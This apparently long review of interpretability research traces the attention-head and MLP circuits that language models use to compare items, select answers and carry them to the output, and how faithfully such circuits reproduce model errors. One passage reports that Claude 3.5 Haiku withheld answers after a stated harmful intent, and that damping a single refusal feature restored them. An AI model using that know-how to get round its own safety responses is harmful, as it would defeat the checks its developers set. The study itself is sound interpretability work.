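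The researchers also ran the reverse test on 330 yes-or-no questions that Vicuna-33B had answered correctly, strengthening the wrong group of heads and switching off the right one. This reversed 63 of the 118 "Yes" answers and 68 of the 212 "No" answers. The other 60% of answers stayed correct, so the model must have other ways to reach them.

The signal is also useful on other kinds of text. Ni and colleagues trained a small classifier whose only input was how strongly the four heads were attending. It reached 87% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, where guessing gives 50% and Vicuna-33B scores 97%. On four sets of true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, it reached 86%, against 90% for the full model.

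Besides the heads that compare relations, the circuit needs other heads to find the right object and direct attention to it. In several of these groups of heads, attention to the right word was 38 to 84% weaker on the hardest completion tasks than on the easiest ones. Ni and colleagues corrected this either by forcing all the attention onto the right word or by copying the attention weights of whichever other head in the model came closest to the right pattern. The table gives the resulting accuracy of Vicuna-33B, with Llama-3-70B for comparison.

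| Tasks | Unmodified | Copied attention | Forced attention | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 62.1% | 68.8% | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Completion with negation | 37.8% | 58.5% | 65.4% | 37.5% |
| Yes or no | 70.2% | 72.1% | 75.9% | 77.9% |

Both methods again require knowing the correct word. Still, the large gain on negation suggests that many of those errors come from attention going to the wrong place, and that the later parts of the model could have produced the answer. The relating heads didn't show the same weakness. Their attention was stronger on the hardest tasks than on the easiest, although the researchers measured it on the solved example in the prompt, not the question itself.

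### Comparing numbers

Ni and colleagues left statements about larger and smaller numbers out of their tests because earlier work had traced that comparison to MLPs. In that work, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the GPT-2 small model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. Across 10,000 prompts, the total probability of valid endings exceeded that of invalid ones by an average of 81.7 percentage points.

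In this circuit, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year's "32" and copy it to the final position, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 make the comparison. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of endings above 32. The layer 11 MLP mainly raises those within about 50 years after the start year, which keeps the war to a plausible length. The layer 8 MLP affects the output mostly through the other three MLPs.

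To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues replaced the start year with "01" everywhere except along the circuit's paths, and the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When they instead corrupted only the circuit, the score fell to −36.6 points, meaning that invalid endings became more likely than valid ones.

The MLPs spread the comparison over many neurons, their individual units. A single neuron can only strengthen or weaken one fixed pattern of outputs, but the right pattern changes with the start year. None of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 MLP computes "greater than" alone, though the combined output of the ten most important comes close.

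This circuit also produces natural errors. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 should choose a number below 32, but it chooses larger ones, and Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit to do so. The comparison works, but the model doesn't recognise that "started" reverses the order. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, GPT-2 used a different set of heads and MLPs and repeated the 32. These were mostly qualitative checks, so they don't show how often either error happens.

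Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked larger models yes-or-no questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six models were at least 98% accurate. The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then patched one head at a time at the final position. The table lists the two heads with the highest recovery in each model. The last column shows whether "yes" and "no" prompts were already separate in the residual stream before the top head's layer.

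| Model | Top head (recovery) | Second head (recovery) | Separate before the top head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 (0.32) | 17.11 (0.28) | No |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5 (0.37) | 24.7 (0.20) | No |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) | Yes |

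In all six models, patching the first digits of the numbers changed the answer. The Qwen models also have a similar structure in the steps that follow. In Qwen2.5 3B, head 20.12 sends information to both 24.5 and 24.7. Of all the heads, 24.5 contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and 24.7 to one that promotes "No". Pushing either head's output along the direction that separates the two answers shifted the model's preference roughly in proportion and often reversed it.

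Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads create the "greater than" signal in Qwen, while in Llama and Gemma it appears earlier and is spread over many components. The evidence for Gemma is fairly clear, since no head stands out and the answers begin to separate seven layers before the top head. The evidence that Llama uses a different mechanism from Qwen is less clear and depends mostly on the last column, because Llama's top head stands out from its second more than Qwen2.5 7B's does.

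That column comes from principal component analysis, which reduces each activation to the two directions along which the prompts vary most. It could therefore miss an answer already present in the Qwen models along some other direction, in which case the heads would be amplifying it. A probe trained to find the answer would be a stronger test. Because the models were nearly always right, the study also can't explain errors such as judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.8.

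Zhang and colleagues, whose *Beyond Patching* method ranks components by gradient patterns, also studied number comparison in GPT-2 small. They compared twelve tasks and looked for components that matter to one family of tasks but not the others. They found two such heads for numerical comparison, 9.1 and 10.7. Restoring only the directions these heads use raised the logit difference by 0.32 for years and 0.40 for prices. These effects are modest but 46 to 80 standard deviations above those from random pairs of components.

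Head 9.1 is also in the 2023 circuit, where it copies the start year. Head 10.7 is not in that circuit, but it is the Negative Name Mover that lowers the logits of words already in the text. Hanna and colleagues found that the copying heads promote the start year itself, which is always a wrong ending. Head 10.7 might help by suppressing the start year, though neither study tested this.

The result also doesn't show that two heads do the whole comparison. A set of nine components that Zhang and colleagues found in all twelve tasks raised the logit difference by 0.99 for years and 0.86 for prices, more than twice as much as the pair did. The method selects components that are distinctive to a task, so it would miss an MLP that many tasks share, even if the comparison happened there. The pair also isn't fully specific to years and prices. The results table marks four significant negative effects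 on the other ten tasks, including a drop of 0.50 on the John and Mary task, although Zhang and colleagues write in the text that there were no significant effects on those tasks.

### Relations between words

The evidence on word meanings suggests a more diffuse process. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to distinguish five kinds of word pair: synonyms, antonyms, a word and a more general one (dog and animal), a word and a more specific one (dog and beagle), and unrelated words. They placed 1,000 pairs of each kind in neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B". Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

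| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| More specific | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| More general | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonym | 49% | 54% | 74% |

Probe accuracy was similar across much of each model, so no layer stood out as the place where a relation is represented. In Llama, the probes did slightly better on MLP outputs than on attention outputs, and generally best on the residual stream, which combines them.

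Even when its accuracy is high, the probe seems to depend partly on which words are present, and not only on how they relate. Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the words, which should turn "more specific" into "more general" and vice versa. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on more general pairs and from 89% to 65% on more specific pairs.

They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few features from a large dictionary. In Llama, they selected 256 of 32,768 features for each relation. Adding these to activations from unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe assigned to the chosen relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from related pairs had less effect. It shifted the probe's output away from the correct relation in 24% of cases for synonyms, 35% for more general words, 41% for more specific words and 62% for antonyms.

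Diera and Scherp take this to mean that Llama stores "more general" redundantly, so that some features remain when others are removed, and stores "more specific" more compactly. But they measured the effect of the interventions only on the probe's answer, not on the model's own output. The sentences also didn't require the model to use the relation, as an analogy question would. And because the researchers averaged the activations over every word in the sentence, they could have missed a signal that a few heads write at one position.

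### Heads shared between relations

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, directly tested whether different relations use different heads. They studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a word in the prompt to become more likely later even when it is irrelevant. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence raises the probability of "Tokyo" relative to "Beijing". Earlier researchers had found heads that contribute to this effect and argued that they were largely specific to each relation.

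The study covers 19 relations in four families: associations (such as countries and their capitals), attributes, parts and wholes, and categories. For each relation, the researchers searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads, out of 1,024, whose removal did most to restore the right answer's lead over the distractor. They repeated the search for each family, and then for all 19 relations together. As in patching, recovery is the share of the lost lead that comes back, and it can exceed 1.

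| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| 80 from the mixed search | 1.46 |
| 80 from the search on that relation | 1.40 |
| 80 from the search on its family | 1.31 |
| 80 from the family search, excluding the mixed set | 0.96 |
| 80 at random | −0.09 |

The mixed set did at least as well on average as sets tailored to each relation. Searches on single relations repeatedly found the same heads, and 75 of the 80 heads in the mixed set appeared in at least one of these searches. Zheng and Shi conclude that the relations share a core, with smaller additions for each family and relation. In a regression on the change in the right answer's lead, the shared part contributed 2.9 logits, the family part 1.0 and the relation-specific part 1.2. In Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the single-relation searches found 79 of the 80 shared heads.

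However, heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in its family, and least well on relations in other families. Removing the narrower sets also did more damage. On ordinary factual prompts with no distractor, the right answer was among the model's top three 82.9% of the time. This rose to 84.1% without the mixed set and fell to 72.3% without the set for countries and capitals. A search on one relation seems to pick up some heads that the model needs for recalling facts.

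These heads affect which candidate wins, so they have more to do with gating and payload transfer than with recognising a relation. The 19 relations also shared them in a test where the relation mattered little, since in every case the heads had to stop copying an earlier answer. The study counted any prompt where the distractor cut the right answer's lead by at least 0.5, even if the model still answered correctly, so a recovery above 1 doesn't measure how many wrong answers became right. In a gentler test on 100 prompts, the researchers replaced the shared heads' final outputs with those from a prompt without the distractor, and recovery was only 0.60. Some of the larger effect may therefore come from removing the heads' normal contribution at every position.

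### How local each stage looks

Comparison seems most concentrated in yes-or-no questions, where researchers found one or two leading attention heads in the Qwen models and four in Vicuna-33B. It seems more spread out when GPT-2 completes a year. The answer format may partly explain this difference, since a yes-or-no answer needs only one signal at one position, whereas completing a year means making some two-digit endings more likely and others less likely. None of the number studies tested both formats on the same model.

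Models recognise sameness more locally than relations that depend on word meanings. GPT-2 and Vicuna both detect sameness with identifiable heads. Vicuna also has heads that link words related by meaning, but most of these heads differ from one relation to another, and the probes detected information about such relations throughout the middle of the model. The linking could still be local if MLPs in many layers build up the meaning of "dog" and a few heads then use it to link "dog" to "animal".

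This comparison is harder because much of the evidence for spread-out processing comes from 8-billion-parameter Llama models, while the clearest evidence for single heads comes from Qwen. Heads 24.5 and 24.7 are sensible places to start looking when Qwen2.5 3B gives a wrong yes-or-no answer about two numbers. There is no comparably short list of heads to check when Llama confuses synonyms.

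## Circuits that select an answer and carry it to the output

After a model has computed how the items in a prompt relate, it still has to select one and output it. In GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads select a name by steering later heads away from the wrong one. Larger models often locate the answer several layers before they retrieve it, and either step can fail on its own.

### The lookback mechanism

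*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls this method a lookback. In a lookback, the model creates a label, such as "first character", at an early word, and attention heads copy it to two other positions. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later position, often the last one in the prompt.

An attention head at the later position builds its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. Where the pointer and address match, the attention weight is high, and the head's output-value part copies the payload to the later position. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because the model processes a story before the question. It cannot prepare for every possible question, but it can label the details so that later heads can find them.

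In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model answers in four steps:

1. It labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. It copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", where they form an address. The payload beside them is the label "first drink".
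3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their labels to the last position as pointers. They match the address at "beer", so attention heads fetch the label "first drink".
4. That label now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same label at "beer", and attention heads fetch the word "beer".

Step 3, the binding lookback, combines comparison and gating, because matching the labels also selects the drink. Step 4, the answer lookback, is payload transfer.

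### Testing each copy of the label

Prakash and colleagues tested this account mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the tests in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They chose these models because all three answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% correctly, and 31% when the story also stated who could see whom. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly, so none of them examined errors the models made on their own.

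Researchers tested the answer lookback with a story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink. They patched the last position with activations from another story, whose answer was "tea", the first drink. From layer 56 onwards, the patch changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original one. At those layers, the patched activation must therefore have carried the label "first drink", and not yet the name of a drink.

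The researchers located the addresses with a similar test. They reversed the order of the story's two sentences, which changed every label but no words. When they copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story into the original, the model's answer switched to the other drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38.

The best evidence for two copies of the labels came from patching the characters and objects, where the labels originate. When the researchers let the change spread freely, the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same. When they held the activations at the two drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model answered with the other drink. This effect appeared in layers 20 to 34.

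Prakash and colleagues also found signs of the same steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories. The pointer appeared in layers 33 to 51, and the answer from layer 59 onward. But the directions encoding the pointer were quite different from those in the restaurant stories, so a repair that pushes activations along a direction found on one set of stories might not work on another.

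### When one character can see another

In the original story, Bob has no belief about the cup, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer becomes "coffee". The researchers took activations from a story with this added sentence, patched them into the model's run on a story where the character could not see, and checked where the patch changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

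| Patched positions | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and everything after it | After 31 |
| Both | 10 onwards |

Patching either position alone had no effect between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues explain this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own label and copies that label to the words of the question. Patching only one position in these layers leaves a pointer and an address that don't match, so the model retrieves nothing new and still answers "unknown".

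This lookback may retrieve Carla's label, which would then lead to the drink she poured. Blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences weakened the effect, as expected if this is right, but stories with two characters are not enough to confirm it. With three characters, all three models still answered the simpler questions, but none consistently solved those about who could see whom. The researchers did not trace these errors, which could come from the visibility lookback or an earlier step.

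These circuits may not be specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studied false-belief questions, mostly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and a separate group of later heads retrieved the answer. The researchers also tested other kinds of mismatch, such as a photograph that no longer matches the scene. They conclude that much of the processing is general-purpose, but leave open whether some steps apply only to beliefs.

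### Longer lists

Labels such as "first" and "second" work well for two characters but become unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers patched the last position of the first prompt with activations from the second. The new answer depends on what those activations contain:

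- The answer is "jam" if they contain a position, because Ann is in the second pair of the second prompt.
- It is "ale" if they contain the name "Ann", which the model then looks up in the first prompt.
- It is "pie" if they contain a direct pointer to the word "pie".

The model needs the direct pointer for questions such as "Who loves tea?" Attention only reaches backwards, so the activation at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea", which comes later. The model has to identify Tim some other way before it can look back at the name.

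Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a list of 20 groups with three items each. Position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from groups near the patched position. The name and the direct pointer mattered more there. A formula combining all three signals made predictions that agreed 95% with the models' output probabilities. If a model names a neighbour of the right item in a long list, a vague position signal is a plausible cause, especially if the other two signals are weak.

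### Finding a place in an image and reading it

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separated finding an answer from reading it in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes both images and text. Each image was a row of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. A typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model had to produce the letter next.

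The researchers paired images that had the same shapes in different orders, with different letters. This invented pair has the same form:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Star, A | Heart, B | Circle, C | Square, D | Star | A |
| Source | Circle, E | Square, F | Heart, G | Star, H | Heart | G |

They then patched activations from the source run into the original run. If a patch carries the finished answer, the original run outputs G. If the patch carries only the location, panel 3, it outputs C, because that is the letter in panel 3 of the original image.

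Patching the whole residual stream at the colon gave both results, depending on the layer. The answer remained A in at least 99.6% of cases for patches at layers up to 20, was mostly C for layers 23 to 29, and was G in at least 95% of cases from layer 30 onwards. So in the middle layers the colon position holds a pointer to a panel, and the model reads the letter afterwards.

To find out where the pointer comes from, the researchers separately patched the queries, keys and values of selected attention heads. The table shows their results, converted to the letters of the invented pair.

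| Position | Patched from the source run | Answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape word in the question | Queries of 8 heads | B, the heart in the original image | 81.0% |
| Shape word | Image keys read by 8 heads | D, from the panel where the source image has its star | 83.1% |
| Shape word | Both of these | C | 95.0% |
| Shape word | Image values read by 16 heads | A, unchanged | 95.4% |
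| Colon | Queries of 32 heads | C | 74.0% |
| Colon | Image values read by the same 32 heads | E, the source image's letter in panel 1 | 93.7% |

The model therefore resolves the pointer at the shape word, before it reaches the end of the question. The queries there carry the requested shape, and the keys carry which shape is in which panel. The values there don't affect the answer because the model doesn't read the letter until the colon, where the queries carry the location and the values carry the letter.

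Gandikota and colleagues call the 16 heads at the shape word "binding heads" and the 32 at the colon "gaze heads". Another 16, the "relay heads", carry the pointer from the shape word to the colon. When the researchers stopped the relay heads from attending to the text, the model kept its original answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads from the same layers.

The same patches could help diagnose a wrong letter, but the study used only pairs that the model answered correctly. The model also has more than one route to the letter. When the researchers blocked the gaze heads from attending to the image, 88.2% of answers stayed the same, because the words between the shape and the colon also carried the letter. When they blocked both routes, only 2.6% did.

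When several panels contain the requested shape, the model also has to exclude those it has already listed. It could do this by tracking how many letters it has written, which panels they came from, or how far along the row it has got. To find out which, the researchers took the activation at a comma after the model had listed panels 2 and 4 of one image, and inserted it at the colon before the model's answer for another image. In the second image, the matching shapes were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. When the activation was inserted at layer 20, the model answered with panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. A count of two would have led to panel 3, and a record of panels 2 and 4 would have led to panel 1, so the activation must have encoded that the model had got as far as panel 4.

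This is a form of gating, and disrupting it can make the model repeat itself. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the last comma from attending to the letter just before it, the model repeated that letter in 67.8% of cases. In lists of objects in ordinary photographs, a similar block made the model repeat an object in 79.6% of cases. The researchers induced these errors, but they suggest that the same mechanism may help explain why long descriptions repeat or skip things.

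### Choosing facts and rules in a proof

Logic problems require several selections in a row. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) examines problems with two rules and three facts. For example, the rules might be "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts might be that A is true, B is false and D is true. If the question is about C, the proof should start with A, because A is true and implies C.

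Gemma 2 9B wrote about 83% of these proofs correctly. To find the heads responsible, the researchers patched in activations from the same problem with a question about E, whose proof starts with D. They found 13 attention heads in four groups. With every other head held at its value for the question about E, these 13 kept 94% of the normal logit difference. The last column shows what remained after the researchers also removed one group.

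| Group | Main head and its attention | Share of normal logit difference without the group |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19.11: over 85% on the conclusion of the right rule | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | 23.6: about 50% on the letter in question | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | 26.12: about 60% on the right fact | 0.17 |
| Decision | 30.9: about 80% on the letter that starts the proof | −1.11 |

A value of −1 means the model answers the question about E as strongly as it would normally answer the one about C. The rule-locating heads find the rule and store information about it at the letter in question. The rule-moving heads carry this information to the position where the proof starts. There, the fact-processing heads find the relevant fact, and the decision heads pick out its letter.

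When models made errors on "or" problems, the first letter of the proof was always wrong, for example B when A was the true fact. Any of the four groups could in principle cause this, and Hong and colleagues leave error analysis to future work. Where to look for the cause may also depend on the model, since some fact-processing heads in Gemma 2 27B bypass the decision heads and affect the output directly.

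*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied longer proofs in five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models wrote out each step, following solved examples in the prompt. Within a step, they were least certain when deciding which known fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right, and Llama 3.1 8B got about 50%.

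The researchers made five kinds of changes to the problems, each designed to alter one decision.

| Change to the prompt | Decision it alters |
|---|---|
| Replace a fact that the proof uses | Which fact to use |
| Rewrite two rules so that the step needs two facts instead of one | Whether to add another fact |
| Move the content of the required rule to a different rule number | Which rule to apply |
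| Replace the fact already chosen in that step | Which rule to apply |
| Change the search order in the solved examples | Which fact to use |

For each change, they patched attention heads at the changed words and just before the model wrote its choice. Heads that mattered at the changed words were reading heads, and those that mattered just before the choice were decision heads. Unlike Hong and colleagues, they did not identify a separate group of moving heads.

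The top 30 decision heads for each decision restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules, and roughly 60 to 85% for deciding whether to add another fact. These 30 are about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers used the same proportion in the other models. Rule selection was especially concentrated, with one head in Llama restoring more than 30% of the difference by itself. Most groups of reading heads restored much less, probably because many heads pick up the same information. The heads that responded to the search order had weaker effects that varied between models.

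Some decision heads seem to act as hubs. In Llama 3.1 8B, head 17.24 helps choose both facts and rules, and it receives information from several reading heads. This makes sense because a valid choice has to meet several conditions at once. The fact must already be known and fit a rule, and it should follow the search order in the examples.

The evidence for hubs is weaker than the evidence that these heads matter. Nguyen and colleagues measured the link between two heads by corrupting the earlier head, recording how the later head's output changed, and putting only that changed output into a clean run. The effect can pass through other parts of the model, so the two heads may not be directly connected. The resulting score also cannot exceed the later head's influence on the answer, so an influential head will tend to look like a hub.

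Zeroing the most important reading and decision heads for all three decisions, about 3% of all heads, cut step accuracy to 0.3% or less in the four models with published figures. Three of the four still wrote about 90% or more of their answers in the correct format, so a model can produce something that looks like a proof after losing the ability to choose valid steps. Some of the damage may come from the zero ablation itself.

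### When the right answer is withheld

Multiple-choice questions add a step because the model has to determine the right answer and also link it to the right letter, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out. A wrong letter therefore doesn't show which step failed.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, describe a failure caused by gating rather than faulty reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer. The model was withholding answers as a safety-related response to the stated intent. The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, still answered every question correctly.

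The analysis uses a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The method splits the two activations behind an attention score into features that represent recognisable concepts. If x_i is approximately the sum of features q_a, and x_j the sum of features k_b, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

x_i · W_QK · x_j ≈ Σ_a Σ_b q_a · W_QK · k_b

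A positive term draws attention to a position, and a negative term pushes attention away.

Normally, a feature that marks the correct option combines with one that represents the need for an answer, producing a positive term that increases attention to that option. The statement of harmful intent added a negative term, from a feature linked to refusal and others linked to harmful content. This reduced attention to the correct option until both options received similar amounts, with the wrong one often receiving slightly more. The accuracy of 48.1% fits this explanation because it is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, whereas a model that always chose the wrong option would score 0%.

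The model had still identified the correct option. The feature that marks the correct option remained stronger there than on the wrong option in about 93% of questions. Goel and colleagues also showed that a later component had not reversed a correct choice by the attention heads. When they reduced the activity of the single refusal feature, attention shifted back and accuracy rose to 93%.

A developer would not normally want this repair, because it removes a safety response, but it shows how a small change at the gating stage can restore an answer the model has already computed. The model would have appeared to be guessing if judged by its accuracy alone.

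## Whether circuits found this way explain errors and survive retesting

Most of these circuits come from prompts the model answers correctly, so they may leave out the parts that cause its mistakes. Each could also be one of many circuits that work equally well, or could stop working when the task is reworded.

### Matching the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues, whose *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* counted GPT-2 small's 884 errors on John and Mary sentences, tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. They ran a model and its circuit on the same prompts and recorded which answer each ranked highest among a fixed list of candidates. They then calculated two percentages:

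- Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives.
- Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly.

Both measures compare the circuit with the model, not with the correct answer. If GPT-2 wrongly answers "John" and the circuit correctly answers "Mary", the circuit has failed to reproduce GPT-2's error.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 small under mean ablation. The manual circuit is the 26-head one from 2022, and automated methods found the other three. ACDC removes connections one at a time if removing them barely changes the output. Edge Pruning tunes a gate on every connection. Faithfulness is on the normalised scale, where 1 matches the full model.

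| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Each prompt has only two candidate names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error must give the right answer. The manual circuit therefore corrects about 85% of GPT-2's mistakes, which means something outside it helped cause them. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces more errors than the others, but it contains a fifth of the model's connections.

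All three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output probabilities, whether or not its answer was right. But errors made up only about 1% of the prompts available for finding circuits, so the methods could have produced circuits that matched the model well overall but poorly on errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in a separate ACDC experiment, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

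The results also depend on the ablation method. Under resample ablation, the manual circuit's error agreement rose to 40.6% and its correct agreement fell to 91.2%. Some of the extra error matches may be accidental, because resampled values can themselves push the circuit towards the wrong name.

### Other tasks, and errors that were nearly right

The gap between the two measures is smaller on other tasks, sometimes because the circuit matches fewer of the model's correct answers. In the docstring task, a four-layer attention-only model has to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. There are 14 candidates, and the model is wrong about 35% of the time. Under mean ablation, an eight-head manual circuit matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. Under resample ablation, the gap narrowed from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on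 correct answers dropped to 47.2%.

An EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections matched the model on 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers, so circuits can reproduce errors. But this circuit still gave a different answer from the model on about a third of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the parts left out of the circuit with constants tuned to imitate the model, the same circuit matched 89.9% of correct answers but only 60.0% of errors.

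Multiple-choice science questions are a better test of whether the rarity of errors explains the problem, since models get many of them wrong. Gemma 2 2B erred on 38.4% of the harder questions that the researchers used to find its circuit. Even so, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

Another possible explanation is that when models make an error, the wrong answer often scores only slightly higher than the right one. If "John" scores just above "Mary", almost any change to the model could reverse the answer, and testing a circuit changes the model a lot. To check this, Zhang and colleagues tried to pair each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. They found matches for 805 of the 884 GPT-2 errors.

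This removed the gap in some multiple-choice cases. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's connections matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close correct answers, compared with 54.9% of errors. On the easier questions, Gemma 2 2B still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at three circuit sizes. The results for Llama's subtraction errors were inconclusive because only 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable partner.

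On the John and Mary sentences, close margins explain little of the manual circuit's gap, which shrank only from 84.3 to 80.1 points. The circuit preserved 94.9% of GPT-2's narrowly correct answers but reversed about 85% of its equally narrow errors. It therefore favours the right name in cases where the full model does not, whereas a noisy copy of GPT-2 should change correct answers and errors at similar rates. Margins account for roughly a third of the EAP-IG circuit's gap, which fell from 57.4 to 39.5 points.

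### Restoring the missing heads

If parts outside the manual circuit cause the errors, adding the right ones back should make the errors return. The manual circuit runs each attention head only at certain positions, such as the second "John", so Zhang and colleagues searched the 3,574 other combinations of head and position for ones to restore. They used gradients to shortlist candidates, tested them by running the circuit, and kept 63 additions that reproduced more errors without lowering correct agreement by more than 0.5 percentage points.

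They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 got wrong. Agreement with GPT-2 rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the prompts it got wrong and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on those it got right.

Two controls make this more convincing. Adding similar sets of randomly chosen heads gave an error agreement of 17 to 41%, with a median of 29%, so having more heads helps somewhat, but which heads they are matters more. The second control left the original circuit unchanged and added a constant push towards the repeated name. When the push was set to produce the same correct agreement as the extension, it reproduced only 20.4% of errors. The 63 additions therefore carry information about which prompts GPT-2 will get wrong, and do not just make the circuit wrong more often.

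The extended circuit matched 137 more of GPT-2's errors than the original circuit did, but 106 fewer of its correct answers. That is a net gain of 31 prompts out of 26,000, which raised overall agreement with GPT-2 from about 98.6% to 98.7%. The percentages also imply that the extended circuit chose the wrong name on about 445 prompts, and that GPT-2 made the same mistake on only 169 of them. So when the extended circuit is wrong, GPT-2 is still more likely to be right than wrong. This is an improvement on the original circuit, which chose the wrong name on roughly 202 prompts, with GPT-2 making the same mistake on about 32.

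The loss might be larger on other data. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, which exceeds the limit set for the search. At that rate, about 219 correct matches would be lost over 26,000 prompts, more than the 137 matched errors gained. The trade is worthwhile for studying why GPT-2 fails, because the original circuit leaves most of its errors unexplained, but it offers almost no benefit for predicting GPT-2's answers in general.

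### Two ways for the wrong name to win

Zhang and colleagues used the 137 recovered errors to trace what the added heads do. One example is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 completes with "Courtney".

Here the added heads bring in information about the object, the bone. This changes how the S-Inhibition Heads read the repeated name, and their altered output changes the Name Movers' queries. The Name Movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Sending only the altered inhibition signal to the Name Movers' queries in the original circuit, with the keys and values fixed, produced the 120 errors traced to such signals.

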